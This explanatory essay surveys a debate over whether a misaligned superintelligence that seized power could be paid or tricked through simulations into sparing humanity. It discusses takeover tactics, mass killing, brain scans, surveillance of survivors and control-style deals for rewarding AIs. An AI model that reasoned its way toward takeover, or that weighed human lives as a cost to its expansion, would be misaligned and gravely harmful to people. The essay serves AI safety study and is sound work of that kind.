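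Across all outcomes, the human simulations have a weight of *p* × *s*, and the AI's simulations have a weight of about *t*. If both numbers are large, the real AI's own weight hardly matters, and a young AI's credence that humans are simulating it is roughly

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + *t*)

To hold this credence near some small value *p*′, the winning AI needs only about *s* × *p*/*p*′ simulations. If humans have one chance in a thousand of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI needs about 100,000 to keep its younger self's credence down to 1 percent. It needs fewer if humans are less likely to win. Bushnaq adds that the simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI.

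Matolcsi answered that running the simulations would take fewer resources than the winning AI would need to pay the copies inside them and outbid humanity. Some humans would give far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI with linear returns wouldn't.

The example shows why payment matters. Suppose each human simulation offers ten planets for one. The human simulations have a total weight of 1,000, so sparing people gains 10,000 planets on this scale and loses about one planet in the real failed worlds. Adding the AI's 100,000 simulations changes neither number, because a young AI inside one of them gains nothing by killing simulated people and loses nothing by sparing them. The added simulations lower the young AI's confidence that humans are simulating it to 1 percent, but they also lower its confidence that its world is real to about 0.001 percent. An AI that multiplies probabilities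 by payoffs should still accept.

To change its younger self's mind, the winning AI would have to reward copies for killing people. A paperclip maximizer can't easily do that, because it was going to turn all its planets into paperclips anyway. It would have to leave planets unused whenever a copy spared people, and so make fewer paperclips. An AI that wants only to survive can do it more easily, because it can reward its copies with servers, which take few resources. Counter-simulations without rewards could also work on an AI that acts on whatever it thinks is most likely, one of the kinds of AI that Matolcsi's large number of simulations was supposed to persuade.

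Bushnaq doubts that such an arms race would happen, because an AI with a good decision theory would ignore the number of simulations. He compares the bargaining to a fight over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob, they may agree to give Bob a small slice, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Simulating Alice many times doesn't make Bob's slice bigger. Humanity's slice might be enough to keep it alive for a billion years, or for only one year. Greenblatt accepts that the slice depends on the chance of winning, but thinks one part in 100 million of the AI's expected resources should be enough to save people's lives.

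### Could anyone exploit such an AI?

In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can make handing over the wallet look like a good bet by naming a large enough reward. The commenter Lao Mein argued that any AI that accepts Matolcsi's offer could be mugged in this way, so others would exploit it long before it could take over the world. Another commenter, Ape in the coat, said that people would have to design the AI to be this gullible, and that the flaw would have horrible consequences elsewhere.

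Greenblatt replied that the offer isn't a mugging, because the AI gets more resources on average. Ape in the coat wasn't satisfied, and compared the offer to tossing a coin, looking at the result, and then inviting somebody to bet on heads at 99 to 1, since the simulators know which world is real and the AI doesn't.

The offer differs from Pascal's mugging because humans intend to pay in every simulation where the AI spares people, and an AI that knows this can work out the odds for itself. The comparison would be right if humans made the offer only where the AI had to give something up. The offer also doesn't need a tiny probability and an astronomical reward, since a fairly modest payment is enough if humans keep control of AI in a fifth of worlds. It begins to look more like a mugging if humans keep control so rarely that they must promise almost everything they own.

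The objection is stronger against an AI that complies just because it has many simulated copies. Everyone else could simulate it too, and Greenblatt expects rival offers to increase the resources needed to influence it until they roughly match the value of that influence. Matolcsi hopes that the AI would think of human simulators first and spare people before considering other simulators' offers.

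### An AI that doesn't listen, or decides too early

Yair Halberstadt made a simpler objection, that the AI might ignore arguments about simulations and turn everyone into paperclips anyway. Greenblatt answered that sparing people is in the AI's interest. Halberstadt replied that this is true only if the AI accepts a whole series of assumptions, and that it might not bother.

Matolcsi considers it one of the most serious objections that an AI might simply dismiss simulation arguments. An AI that did so might not be clever enough to escape its makers and take over the world, but plenty of politically shrewd people would never let a simulation argument influence them, and an AI could be the same. Mitchell Porter compared theories of acausal trade to particle physics before 2012. Physicists correctly predicted the Higgs boson, but they also wrote thousands of papers about other new particles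 that were supposed to come with it, and those haven't appeared. A superintelligence might likewise have strange ideas about reality that don't include acausal trade.

Even an AI that takes the argument seriously faces a problem Greenblatt raised. It would give up the most by sparing people early on, when it may still predict poorly. A commenter, Buck, suggested that the AI could keep people alive until it could run powerful simulations, check whether the trade was worthwhile, and kill them if it wasn't. If it killed them, it would no longer have to leave them some sunlight. Greenblatt replied that most of the expected loss from sparing people would come before that point. The AI could avoid much of this loss by killing everyone and scanning their brains, but people don't want that.

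Simulations may help here because the AI only has to suspect that somebody is watching and guess what they would reward, which is easier than accurately modeling a distant civilization.

### Evidence from current models

Developers can already try rewarding an AI directly. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that they give an AI whatever it wants that is inexpensive to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. In its example, an AI wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1 percent chance of a reward of 0. The developers give it a reward of 1 after every task, plus a small bonus for good work. The AI should then try to take over only if its chance of success is greater than about 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep rewarding it this way.

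An AI that trusts its developers completely would therefore need a 99 percent chance of success. If it thinks they are only 50 percent likely to keep paying, it needs a 49.5 percent chance. Developers can build trust by paying reliably over thousands of tasks. Humans in another branch have never paid the AI anything, so it has to judge from general reasoning and old forum posts whether they will.

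The essay compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog. The dog obeys its trainer when that is the best way to get food, but not when it has found a spilled bag of food. An AI that has taken over the world is like the dog with the bag, so the distant humans' offer works only if the AI suspects that its reward isn't real.

The essay's author tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and showed it a draft to explain the purpose. The model mostly denied having preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it rejected both options. The author made the donation but wasn't sure how far to believe the model. Two attempts prove little, but they show that it can be hard to find out what an AI wants even when the person paying can ask it directly.

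Researchers have also given language models questions about decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions based on problems like the predictor with two boxes. One question describes two exact copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The first copy chooses before the second, which doesn't see the choice. An agent that follows CDT defects, because its choice can't affect the other copy's. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does may cooperate.

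The researchers measure how similar two models are by counting how often their answers match. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1 percent of the time. The paper's main result is that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. This is some evidence that models can respond to how similar they are to another player, as acausal trade may require. But a paperclip maximizer and the humans paying it have much less in common than two language models, and a model gives up nothing by answering a puzzle, whereas an AI could give up whole galaxies by sparing humanity.

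## What sparing humans would cost the AI

Giving up Earth would take almost nothing of value from an AI with a universe to use. But leaving people alive may slow the AI down, and galaxies move out of its reach during the delay. It could lose far more if the survivors put its victory at risk. The sparing cost *c* must include all of these losses.

### One planet and its sunlight

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. Light leaving Earth today can reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, the distance to the cosmic event horizon. The reachable region has about 20 billion galaxies, which together contain between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars.

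If every star has one planet as useful as Earth, the AI gives up between one part in 10<sup>21</sup> and one part in 10<sup>23</sup> of the resources it could reach. The share is even smaller by mass, because Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, or roughly one part in 10<sup>27</sup> of the mass of all reachable stars.

People also need sunlight. The AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, and it would have to leave a gap for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. The fraction of sunlight that hits it is

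π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, uses this number in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) to answer people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give away $77 just because he can afford to. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could earn their sunlight by working for the AI, since it could probably produce more with that sunlight than they could.

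This is a good argument about an AI that has no reason to spare anyone, but the deal is meant to give it a reason. Arnault would presumably give up $77 if he expected $100 in return, and the humans in successful worlds have galaxies to offer. The fraction also counts only the Sun's light. Ord puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts and the starlight of the whole reachable universe at 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts, so Earth's share of the total is 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup>.

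The Sun matters more at first, when it is the AI's only star. But if the AI's industry works in proportion to its power supply, letting sunlight through to Earth would make a year-long job take about a seventieth of a second longer.

The AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and an AI needs mass to make computers. If sparing people meant leaving the Sun whole, the AI would give up one star. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt puts the long-term loss from giving humans an entire star at far less than one part in 10<sup>20</sup>, which agrees with Ord's count. But the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away, so an AI that had to do all its heavy building there would lose at least four years,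 which would be worth much more to it than the star. Alternatively, the AI could take the Sun apart and light Earth artificially.

### Delay

The fastest way to start colonizing space may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes. Industry on that scale could boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares adds that the AI could burn the biosphere for fuel, and recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that area. An AI running on Earth's sunlight would therefore save about ten days at most by burning the biosphere.

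Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach for every year a civilization delays. The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light-year a year. Because volume goes up with the cube of the radius, the fraction lost is three times as large as the change in radius:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. Three galaxies out of 20 billion gives nearly the same fraction, which hardly changes for spacecraft travelling at 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. These limits assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

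The AI would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1 percent. Ord therefore sees no need for a civilization to rush, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by even one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi suggests that the AI could leave people alone and build its industry on Mars while it made sure it could trust its successors, so sparing humans might cause little extra delay.

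The AI could lose more by waiting if other civilizations are spreading towards us, because they will take some of the space it doesn't reach in time. Matolcsi assumes that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common, one would already have taken Earth. Dividing one light-year by 100 million light-years gives Matolcsi's maximum loss of one part in 100 million for each year of delay.

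This is a ratio of distances, whereas Ord's is a ratio of volumes. Suppose aliens live 100 million light-years away in every direction, and they and the AI all expand at nearly the speed of light. They meet halfway, 50 million light-years from Earth. If the AI starts a year late, they meet half a light-year closer to Earth. This shrinks the radius of the AI's territory by one part in 100 million, and its volume by about three parts in 100 million.

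The maximum loss should therefore be about three times as high as Matolcsi's, or 0.00000003. In the earlier example with success in 20 percent of worlds, the humans' offer was worth only 0.000000025 to the AI, so the AI would no longer gain by sparing humanity. But this is a pessimistic case, since it assumes that aliens are on every side and as close as Matolcsi thinks likely.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares's post and guessed that the delay would be a month rather than a year. He thought people at Soares's institute should guess hours or days, because they expect AI to advance much more suddenly. Overall, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing everyone.

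Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks keeping the Earth in good condition would delay it longer, but by less than three years and probably less than one. He estimates that the AI would lose under a billionth of its resources in either case. This fits Ord's figures, which imply that a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion and three years' delay loses one part in 1.7 billion. Greenblatt's estimate is too low if there are aliens 100 million light-years away on every side, because even a month's delay would then lose the AI 2.5 billionths of its resources.

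### When a short delay matters more

These fractions apply to an AI that doesn't mind when it gets its resources. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 1 percent of the total from a year's delay, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. A promise of one part in 10 million couldn't make up for that. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to make a deal with humans beforehand.

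An AI with rivals could also lose a lot by delaying. Suppose two equally strong AIs are both doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters for people. The other is then twice its size. If they divide the universe in that proportion, the AI that paused gets a third of it instead of half. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' lead can win one AI a much larger share, even though a delay that short barely changes the total available. If both AIs paused for a month, each would lose only one part in 60 billion, so the loss from sparing humans depends heavily on whether they could agree to pause and trust each other to keep the agreement.

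Even a patient AI with no rivals would give up an enormous amount in absolute terms by sparing humans. One commenter under Greenblatt's post estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would in 3 billion years. Another disputed the idea that an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a small fraction of its resources on them, arguing that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1 percent of it toward apples.

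This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the AI's kindness, but less so for people who can pay. Kindness would still make the deal easier. If the AI would give up a fraction *k* of its resources to keep people alive for reasons of its own, the payment only has to make up the difference:

*w* × *f* > *c* − *k*

Greenblatt gives a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough to use more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive, which would cover about half a year's delay. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that human societies willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. But *k* could be negative. An AI that particularly wanted to turn Earth into a data centre, or that didn't like humans, would ask for more than *c*.

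### Danger from the survivors

Habryka thinks the AI would lose much more than this by sparing humanity. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, he first argued that an AI that couldn't turn Earth into an ideal starting base would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. Ord's figures make this hard to believe if the AI loses only time. Habryka's other, stronger argument is that an AI that has only just taken over might still lose everything, and in each extra year it spends getting started, somebody could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could hit.

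Soares makes a similar point about the people themselves, who might build a second superintelligence. He expects killing them to be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

A small risk of losing everything is far worse for the AI than a few years' delay. If sparing people raises the AI's chance of losing by *r*, the AI gives up a fraction *r* of what it could expect to have. A one-in-a-million risk is as bad for it as 5,000 years of delay. If the risk were one in a thousand, humans in successful worlds would have to offer more than a thousandth of everything they owned, even if successful and failed worlds had equal measure.

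The AI could use some of its resources to reduce this risk. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter under Soares's post imagined several superintelligent police for every person, and argued that they would need little energy compared with what human bodies use. If the AI used 10,000 watts to guard each person, 100 times what a human body uses, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, or about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output.

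Matolcsi's terms allow this kind of policing, and an AI with robots everywhere and no serious rivals should be able to make the risk extremely small. But the survivors would live under permanent surveillance, and the payers would have to decide whether that counted as living freely.

Habryka's argument applies best to the period before that, when the AI still depends on factories and power stations that people could sabotage. Matolcsi replied that even then he couldn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help the AI. How much the AI would lose by sparing people therefore depends a lot on when it has to start.

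### Deaths during the takeover

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and his later comments were somewhat more pessimistic. Most of that extinction risk comes from the AIs expanding their industry after taking over. A small payment could help most with this risk, because the AIs would have to give up very little to keep people alive.

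In worlds where industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. He doubts that very small incentives would do much to prevent these deaths.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning if it kills a billion people and a 98 percent chance if it kills nobody. By choosing the peaceful plan, it would lose about 1 percent of what it could expect to have, the same loss as from a 50-million-year delay. Matolcsi's deductions for each death would be negligible by comparison.

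People disagree about how often killing humans would help an AI. One commenter under Greenblatt's post thinks it would help almost any AI that isn't overwhelmingly powerful, because humans could launch missiles, sabotage its equipment or build a competitor. An AI with enough robots might therefore release an engineered virus to remove these threats. Greenblatt compares takeovers to human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, whereas an AI that built up its power slowly might keep human allies and never need to kill anyone.

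Other commenters replied that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule. This weakens the comparison with coups but doesn't affect Greenblatt's point about provoking a response. Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war, since the weapons are already in place and would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

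The more rogue AIs there are in different situations, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from a pandemic or a war. Failed takeover attempts could also kill a great many people before any AI succeeded.

### Shelters and brain scans

The AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth habitable. Greenblatt imagines it expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, then moving everyone into them, slowing down if necessary so that people don't die in the meantime. It would then continue expanding, even if that boiled the oceans, and could improve the shelters as it grew richer.

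The AI could also move people off Earth. Lifting 8 billion people out of Earth's gravity would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> joules, which Earth receives from the Sun in about three minutes. If each person needed 100 times their own weight in spacecraft and supplies, it would take about five hours of sunlight. The main burden on the AI would be the time needed to build them somewhere to live. Their bodies need only about 800 billion watts in total, as Yudkowsky observes, and that is about four millionths of the sunlight now falling on Earth.

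Brain scans might take even fewer resources. The AI could scan everyone's brain, let their bodies die, and either run the scans as software or store them. Greenblatt's post suggests that keeping people only as software would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. By Ord's figures, this is equivalent to less than two days' delay, which seems very little time to find and scan 8 billion people. In the comments, Greenblatt says that the delays for scans and shelters seem comparable, so an AI wouldn't necessarily save much by scanning people.

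A stored scan could be more useful to the AI than a living person. One commenter pointed out that an AI with scans could put off deciding what to do with people until it knew who wanted them, and could rebuild the solar system for them later.

It is unclear whether scanning people would satisfy the payers. Greenblatt counts scanning people against their will as death, unless they would accept it after thinking it over. He also counts a scan as death if nobody ever runs it. One commenter expected most people to choose life as software eventually if it offered a far higher standard of living. Another thought that many people, especially those who believe in an afterlife, would find being scanned and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared about people's wishes would keep them physically alive, since that takes only slightly more resources.

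An AI that cares only about payment will choose whichever option leaves it with the most. If the payers offered the same amount for scans as for people left alone on Earth, it would always choose scans, as long as they were cheaper. Let *c*<sub>E</sub> and *f*<sub>E</sub> be the cost and the payment for leaving people alone on Earth, and *c*<sub>S</sub> and *f*<sub>S</sub> the cost and the payment for scans. The AI leaves people on Earth only if

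*w* × (*f*<sub>E</sub> − *f*<sub>S</sub>) > *c*<sub>E</sub> − *c*<sub>S</sub>

In Matolcsi's list of payments, *f*<sub>S</sub> is at most a fifth of *f*<sub>E</sub>. If scans use almost none of the AI's resources, *f*<sub>E</sub> has to be about 1.25 times as large as it would be without a payment for scans. That increase seems reasonable in exchange for saving some people's minds when the AI won't spare their bodies.

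The list omits what the payers would give for people in shelters on a ruined Earth. These people would be physically alive, but neither they nor their children would live freely on Earth. If the payers care about this, they will have to offer clearly less for shelters than for an intact planet.

### The offer for each kind of sparing

The table gives the minimum offer, *c*/*w*, for three ratios *w* of successful to failed worlds. It assumes a patient AI with linear returns, no rivals and, except where stated, no aliens nearby. It leaves out the extra payment needed to make the AI prefer Earth to scans. The figures for risk and for a peaceful takeover are the invented ones used above.

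If *w* is 1 percent, the one part in 10 million that Matolcsi hopes to raise would be enough to keep Earth intact even with a three-year delay, provided there are no aliens nearby. If *w* is one billionth, that share wouldn't be enough even for brain scans.

| What the AI accepts | Sparing cost *c* | Offer if *w* is 50% | Offer if *w* is 1% | Offer if *w* is one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing one planet or star, with no delay | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 in 10 trillion |
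| Keeping people only as brain scans | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moving people into shelters, with one month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 30 billion | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 60 |
| Keeping Earth intact, with one year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 |
| Keeping Earth intact, with three years' delay | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 17 million | 3 in 5 |
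| One year's delay, with aliens 100 million light-years away on every side | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 330,000 | More than everything |
| A one-in-a-million risk of losing to the survivors | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | More than everything |
| A peaceful takeover that is 1% less likely to succeed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | Everything | More than everything |

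## How much successful branches of humanity could pay

The rarer successful worlds are, the more each must offer, so the deal depends heavily on the ratio *w*. As Soares stresses, a 10 percent chance that humanity succeeds doesn't imply that 10 percent of branches succeed. One commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* nevertheless estimates *w* from humanity's chance of success. The commenter puts that chance at 10 percent, give or take a factor of ten, and suggests offering ten planets for one, which would be just enough if 10 percent of branches succeeded.

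### A 20 percent chance without 20 percent of branches

A person may be unsure about facts that are the same in nearly every branch. In Soares's example, either the facts of computer science allow a civilization to reach a safe superintelligence despite blundering, or the problem is far too hard for a civilization like ours. Similarly, a physicist might think there is more than one chance in a billion that something can travel faster than light, without believing that one photon in every billion does. Soares guesses that humanity's fate is already "grossly overdetermined", one way or the other.

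Suppose the problem has a 20 percent chance of being easy, in which case 99 percent of branches succeed, and an 80 percent chance of being hard, in which case one branch in a million succeeds. Humanity's overall chance of success is then 19.8 percent. If we treat that as the share of branches that succeed, *w* is about 0.25, and successful humans could pay for a year's delay with about one part in 1.2 billion of what they own.

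But more than 99 percent of the chance of a takeover comes from the hard case, where *w* is one in a million and the successful humans must offer one part in 5,000. In the easy case, they could be very generous, but there would be few failed worlds to help.

An AI that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) might treat the difficulty of alignment like a coin toss, and accept payment from a possible world where alignment is easy. Greenblatt thinks the deal can work without many worlds if the AI roughly follows UDT and has a reasonable prior. However, if alignment is easy only in worlds with different facts of computer science, those worlds may be as impossible as ones with a different value of pi. Soares points out that nobody yet has a good account of how an updateless agent should reason about such worlds.

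### Seventy-five coin tosses

To show how quickly the money could run out, Soares supposes that a failed branch was 75 even-odds quantum events away from victory. Each event is like a coin toss that has to come up heads, so each one halves the measure of the branches that succeed. After 75 of them, the successful branches have a measure of

2<sup>−75</sup> ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>

or about one part in 38 sextillion. If the humans there gave the AI everything they owned, it would gain that fraction of a universe. By Ord's figures, a universe means between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> reachable stars, so the gain is worth between 0.03 and 2.6 stars. The humans can no longer afford one star once they are somewhere between 70 and 77 tosses from success, depending on the star count. Soares's 75 falls within this range.

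Soares chose the number because it marks this threshold. He is asking how much luck it would take to save a population that would otherwise come nowhere close to succeeding. He isn't estimating humanity's chances or claiming that fewer than one in 2<sup>75</sup> possible human populations would succeed. As a very rough rule, he suggests that the population would need about as many lucky coin tosses as it would take to specify a safe superintelligence, given what its people already know.

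If sparing people also delays the AI, the humans reach the limit of what they can offer much sooner. The table gives the largest number of coin tosses that can separate humanity from success while the AI still gains from the deal. It assumes 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars and uses the previous section's figures for what the AI loses by sparing people.

| What the AI gives up | If humans pay everything they own | If humans pay one part in 10 million |
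|---|---|---|
| One star, with no delay | 73 tosses | 49 tosses |
| Enough to keep people as brain scans | 39 | 16 |
| One month | 35 | 12 |
| One year | 32 | 8 |
| One year, with aliens 100 million light-years away on every side | 24 | 2 |
| A one-in-a-million risk of losing to the survivors | 19 | None |

Matolcsi writes that the argument fails only if the chance of success is "astronomically low", which is true if the AI gives up only a planet or a star. But if the AI also loses a year, and humans pay the one part in 10 million that Matolcsi hopes to raise, the deal fails when fewer than about one branch in 500 succeeds. Matolcsi's own estimate of the loss from the delay is higher, at one part in 100 million, and would require humanity to succeed in more than one branch in eleven. Humans in the successful branches could pay more.

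### Making low odds matter less

Matolcsi also suggests ways to keep an AI from dismissing humans because they rarely succeed. The successful humans could simulate civilizations even less coordinated than their own. An AI that took over such a civilization might suspect that more competent versions of humanity exist and usually succeed. They could also give the simulated world a much smaller reachable universe. The AI might then think that the world outside was far larger than its own, and that even a tiny share of it was worth having.

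The third idea is for the simulators to tamper with the simulated AI's thinking, so that whenever it tried to calculate humanity's chances, it would conclude that they were very low. An AI in a real failed world that reached the same conclusion then couldn't trust it. Matolcsi doubts whether it would be ethical to do this to a mind one has created.

Greenblatt replied that these tricks matter only if the AI follows causal decision theory (CDT) or reasons badly about decisions. This seems right for a paperclip maximizer that cares about all branches, since none of the tricks gives humans more to pay it with. Matolcsi sees the first trick as a way for competent civilizations to insure less competent ones, which would add other payers.

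### When the branches split

The number of coin tosses humanity needs depends on when the payers' branch split off from the failed one. If it split just before the takeover, it contains almost the same people, who have strong reason to care about the ones who died, but nearly all such branches fail too. Branches that split off long ago succeed more often, but they have many more lost populations to save and less reason to choose any particular one. If the split was early enough, the payers are other species.

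Soares doesn't know how long ago successful branches would have had to split from ours. He suggests the point of no return might be weeks, months or years before the end, but not decades, because over decades quantum events change who is born. Elsewhere in the discussion, he guesses the split would have to be at least a generation ago. Even then, changes in the weather would have to produce a population unusually good at handling AI, and he expects very few populations to be that good. He says he has no idea how many lucky events in the 1880s it would have taken to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science.

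Matolcsi and Soares misunderstood each other at first. Soares had written that the branches containing the people who died would have to split "close to the last minute", and Matolcsi took this to mean the last 60 seconds. He agreed that nothing could change the outcome by then, but didn't see why that mattered. Two years from now, most branches will contain someone with Matolcsi's memories and identity card, and Matolcsi would count that person as himself and expect him to want to save the others.

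Soares thinks people are much stricter about who counts as the same person. He once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and lament that someone else would get to eat it.

Greenblatt is closer to Matolcsi on this. Many people are over 50, so they also exist in branches that split off 35 years ago, and they care about other versions of themselves and their children. Greenblatt guesses that the split would reduce what they would be willing to pay by less than a factor of ten.

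Matolcsi would go back further, and asks why humanity needs a good chance of winning from today's position rather than from its position 200 years ago. The payers only have to be similar enough to people in the failed world that Matolcsi's proposal is evidence that one of them would make a similar one. They don't have to remember anyone in that world. Matolcsi doesn't think this requires much, since people in most civilizations building AI would be unsure beforehand whether they would succeed, which gives them a reason to make such a plan.

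As for the many lost populations, Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of saved worlds to failed ones matters. The formula supports this, because if there are a thousand failed branches for each successful one, *w* is a thousandth, which already accounts for the thousand populations that each successful branch has to save. Going further back probably raises *w* and lowers the fraction *f* that the payers are willing to give.

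Branches of humanity that split from ours long before the takeover could pay the AI much more than those that split off recently. In an invented example, humans whose branch split off a year before the takeover would give 1 percent of everything they own, but *w* is only 2<sup>−75</sup>, so the AI gains less than a hundredth of a star. Humans whose branch split off 50 years earlier would give only one part in 10 million, but for them *w* is 1 percent. Although they care 100,000 times less, their offer is worth one part in a billion of a universe, enough to pay for five years' delay.

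That result depends on success becoming fairly common as one goes further back in time. Soares doubts that humanity survives in even 1 percent of the branches that have split off in the past 12,000 years, because the course of recorded history makes failure look overdetermined to him. If the true figure is one in a million, the same offer of one part in 10 million pays for about four and a half hours.

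The two also disagree about who would be responsible for the rescue. Matolcsi says that if people here decide to pay if they win, their decision is evidence that others would pay too, and so is partly responsible for saving people here. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepts the comparison if the rescuers are a much wiser civilization that split off long ago. But he argues that if they are genetic copies of people alive today, their decisions should be strongly correlated with decisions made here.

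### What one person's work implies

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argue that Soares can't consistently believe the success rate is as low as 2<sup>−75</sup>, because he has made a career of trying to raise it. Greenblatt's version goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Soares is 35, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if he had never existed. If his work made much less difference than that, he should probably be doing something else.
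2. Whether he or some other child was born depended on a small quantum event about 35 years ago.
3. One quantum event can therefore change the chance of success by one in 10 billion.
4. Seventy-five such events can presumably change it by at least as much.

If that event had even odds, half of the branches contain Soares, and humanity must succeed in at least one in 10 billion of those. That is at least one in 20 billion of all branches since the event, or about 2 trillion times 2<sup>−75</sup>.

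Greenblatt gives a second version for branches that split off only ten years ago, too late to affect whether Soares was born. Suppose that ten lucky coin tosses could change the weather, or who was born nearby, so that he avoided an illness and worked one more week. If his whole contribution takes 20 years, the extra week is about a thousandth of it and reduces the risk by one in 10 trillion. Only one branch in 1,024 gets all ten tosses right, but even after accounting for that, the success rate is millions of times higher than 2<sup>−75</sup>.

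Matolcsi adds that accidents like this happen all the time. In any year, somebody as important as Soares has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of dying, becoming seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal. The luckiest tenth of branches a year from now should therefore contain at least a few days more of such people's work than a typical branch. If those extra days change the chance of success by less than 2<sup>−72</sup>, Matolcsi calculates that a whole year of work changes it by at most 2<sup>−62</sup>. Such work might still be worthwhile with a whole universe at stake. But if Soares's number had been 2<sup>−100</sup>, Matolcsi thinks he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

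Soares answered that a fixed outcome is no reason to give up, since someone in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether it would survive should still try to save it. Another commenter compared working on AI safety to voting, which can be worthwhile even though one vote almost never decides an election, because many similar people are making the same choice.

Matolcsi had anticipated this reply. If Soares justifies his work by saying that his choice is correlated with the choices of people in worlds that are still undecided, he can't easily deny that a decision to pay misaligned AIs would be correlated with theirs too.

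The argument has a gap, which Greenblatt partly admits. The one-in-10-billion figure is an average over everything Soares doesn't know, including how hard the problem is. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that humanity's fate is finely balanced, in which case his work improves the odds by one in 10 million. In the other 99.9 percent of cases, his work makes practically no difference. The average is still one in 10 billion, and he still has a good reason to go to work. But if humanity is in fact doomed, the success rate could be 2<sup>−100</sup>.

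The argument shows that anyone who thinks AI safety work is worthwhile must take seriously the possibility that humanity's fate is finely balanced. It doesn't show that success is reasonably common in worlds where humanity is bound to fail, which are the worlds that most need the money.

### What one in 10 billion would buy

Even if the argument worked perfectly, the guaranteed success rate would be too low to pay for much. If humanity succeeds in one branch in 10 billion, successful humans who handed over everything would give the AI one part in 10 billion of a universe. A year's delay loses the AI one part in 5 billion, twice as much, so they could buy at most half a year's delay.

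Successful branches could still pay for brain scans with about 1 percent of everything they owned. Matolcsi hopes to raise one part in 10 million, which would be worth about 100,000 stars to the AI but would cover less than two seconds of delay.

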